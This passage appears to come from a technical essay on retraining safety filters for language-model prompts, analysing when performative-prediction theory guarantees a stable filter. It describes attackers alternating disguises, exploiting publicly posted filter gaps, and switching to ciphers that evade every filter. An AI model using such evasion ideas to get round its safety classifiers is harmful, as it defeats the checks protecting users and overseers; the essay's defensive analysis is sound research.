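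If the condition fails, retraining may never settle on one filter. Suppose attackers have two disguises and use whichever one the current filter passes. A team that trains only on last week's traffic learns to block one disguise, the attackers switch to the other, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Sangfor's method of keeping examples from every round would end this cycle if some filter in the class can block both disguises.

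The condition assumes unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require s to be less than half of γ/β, and the number of prompts in their theorem grows exponentially with the number of features. For 4,096 activations, that number could easily exceed 10^4,000 per round. This is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough, but a team can't use it to decide how many prompts to label.

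The assumptions also fit attackers poorly. A small change in a filter may open a gap, and if somebody posts it on a forum, a large share of attacks can shift to exploiting it within days. The theory requires the same filter to produce the same traffic whenever the team deploys it, but attackers remember what they learn, so restoring last year's filter would not bring back last year's attacks. The curvature condition can hold for a probe whose training penalises large weights, but generally not for a fine-tuned language model. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this condition by changing the assumption about how the distribution responds.

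*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition when only part of the data changes in response to the filter. If 90% of prompts would be the same whichever filter the team deployed, retraining can tolerate ten times the sensitivity. This may help with false alarms, since most harmless users never think about the filter. It helps little with the miss rate, which depends only on the people most likely to react.

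A stable filter may still be a bad one. If every attacker has switched to a cipher that no filter in the class can detect, retraining returns the same filter each time, and that filter misses every attack.

Nobody appears to have measured how real traffic responds to a range of deployed models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that no dataset of such measurements is known, and the experiments it covers use simulated responses. A team therefore can't check whether its own s is small enough. It can measure the response to each version directly by sampling traffic after deployment. But harmful prompts are rare in live traffic, and attackers may have changed tactics before the team finds the 766 it needs for round ten.
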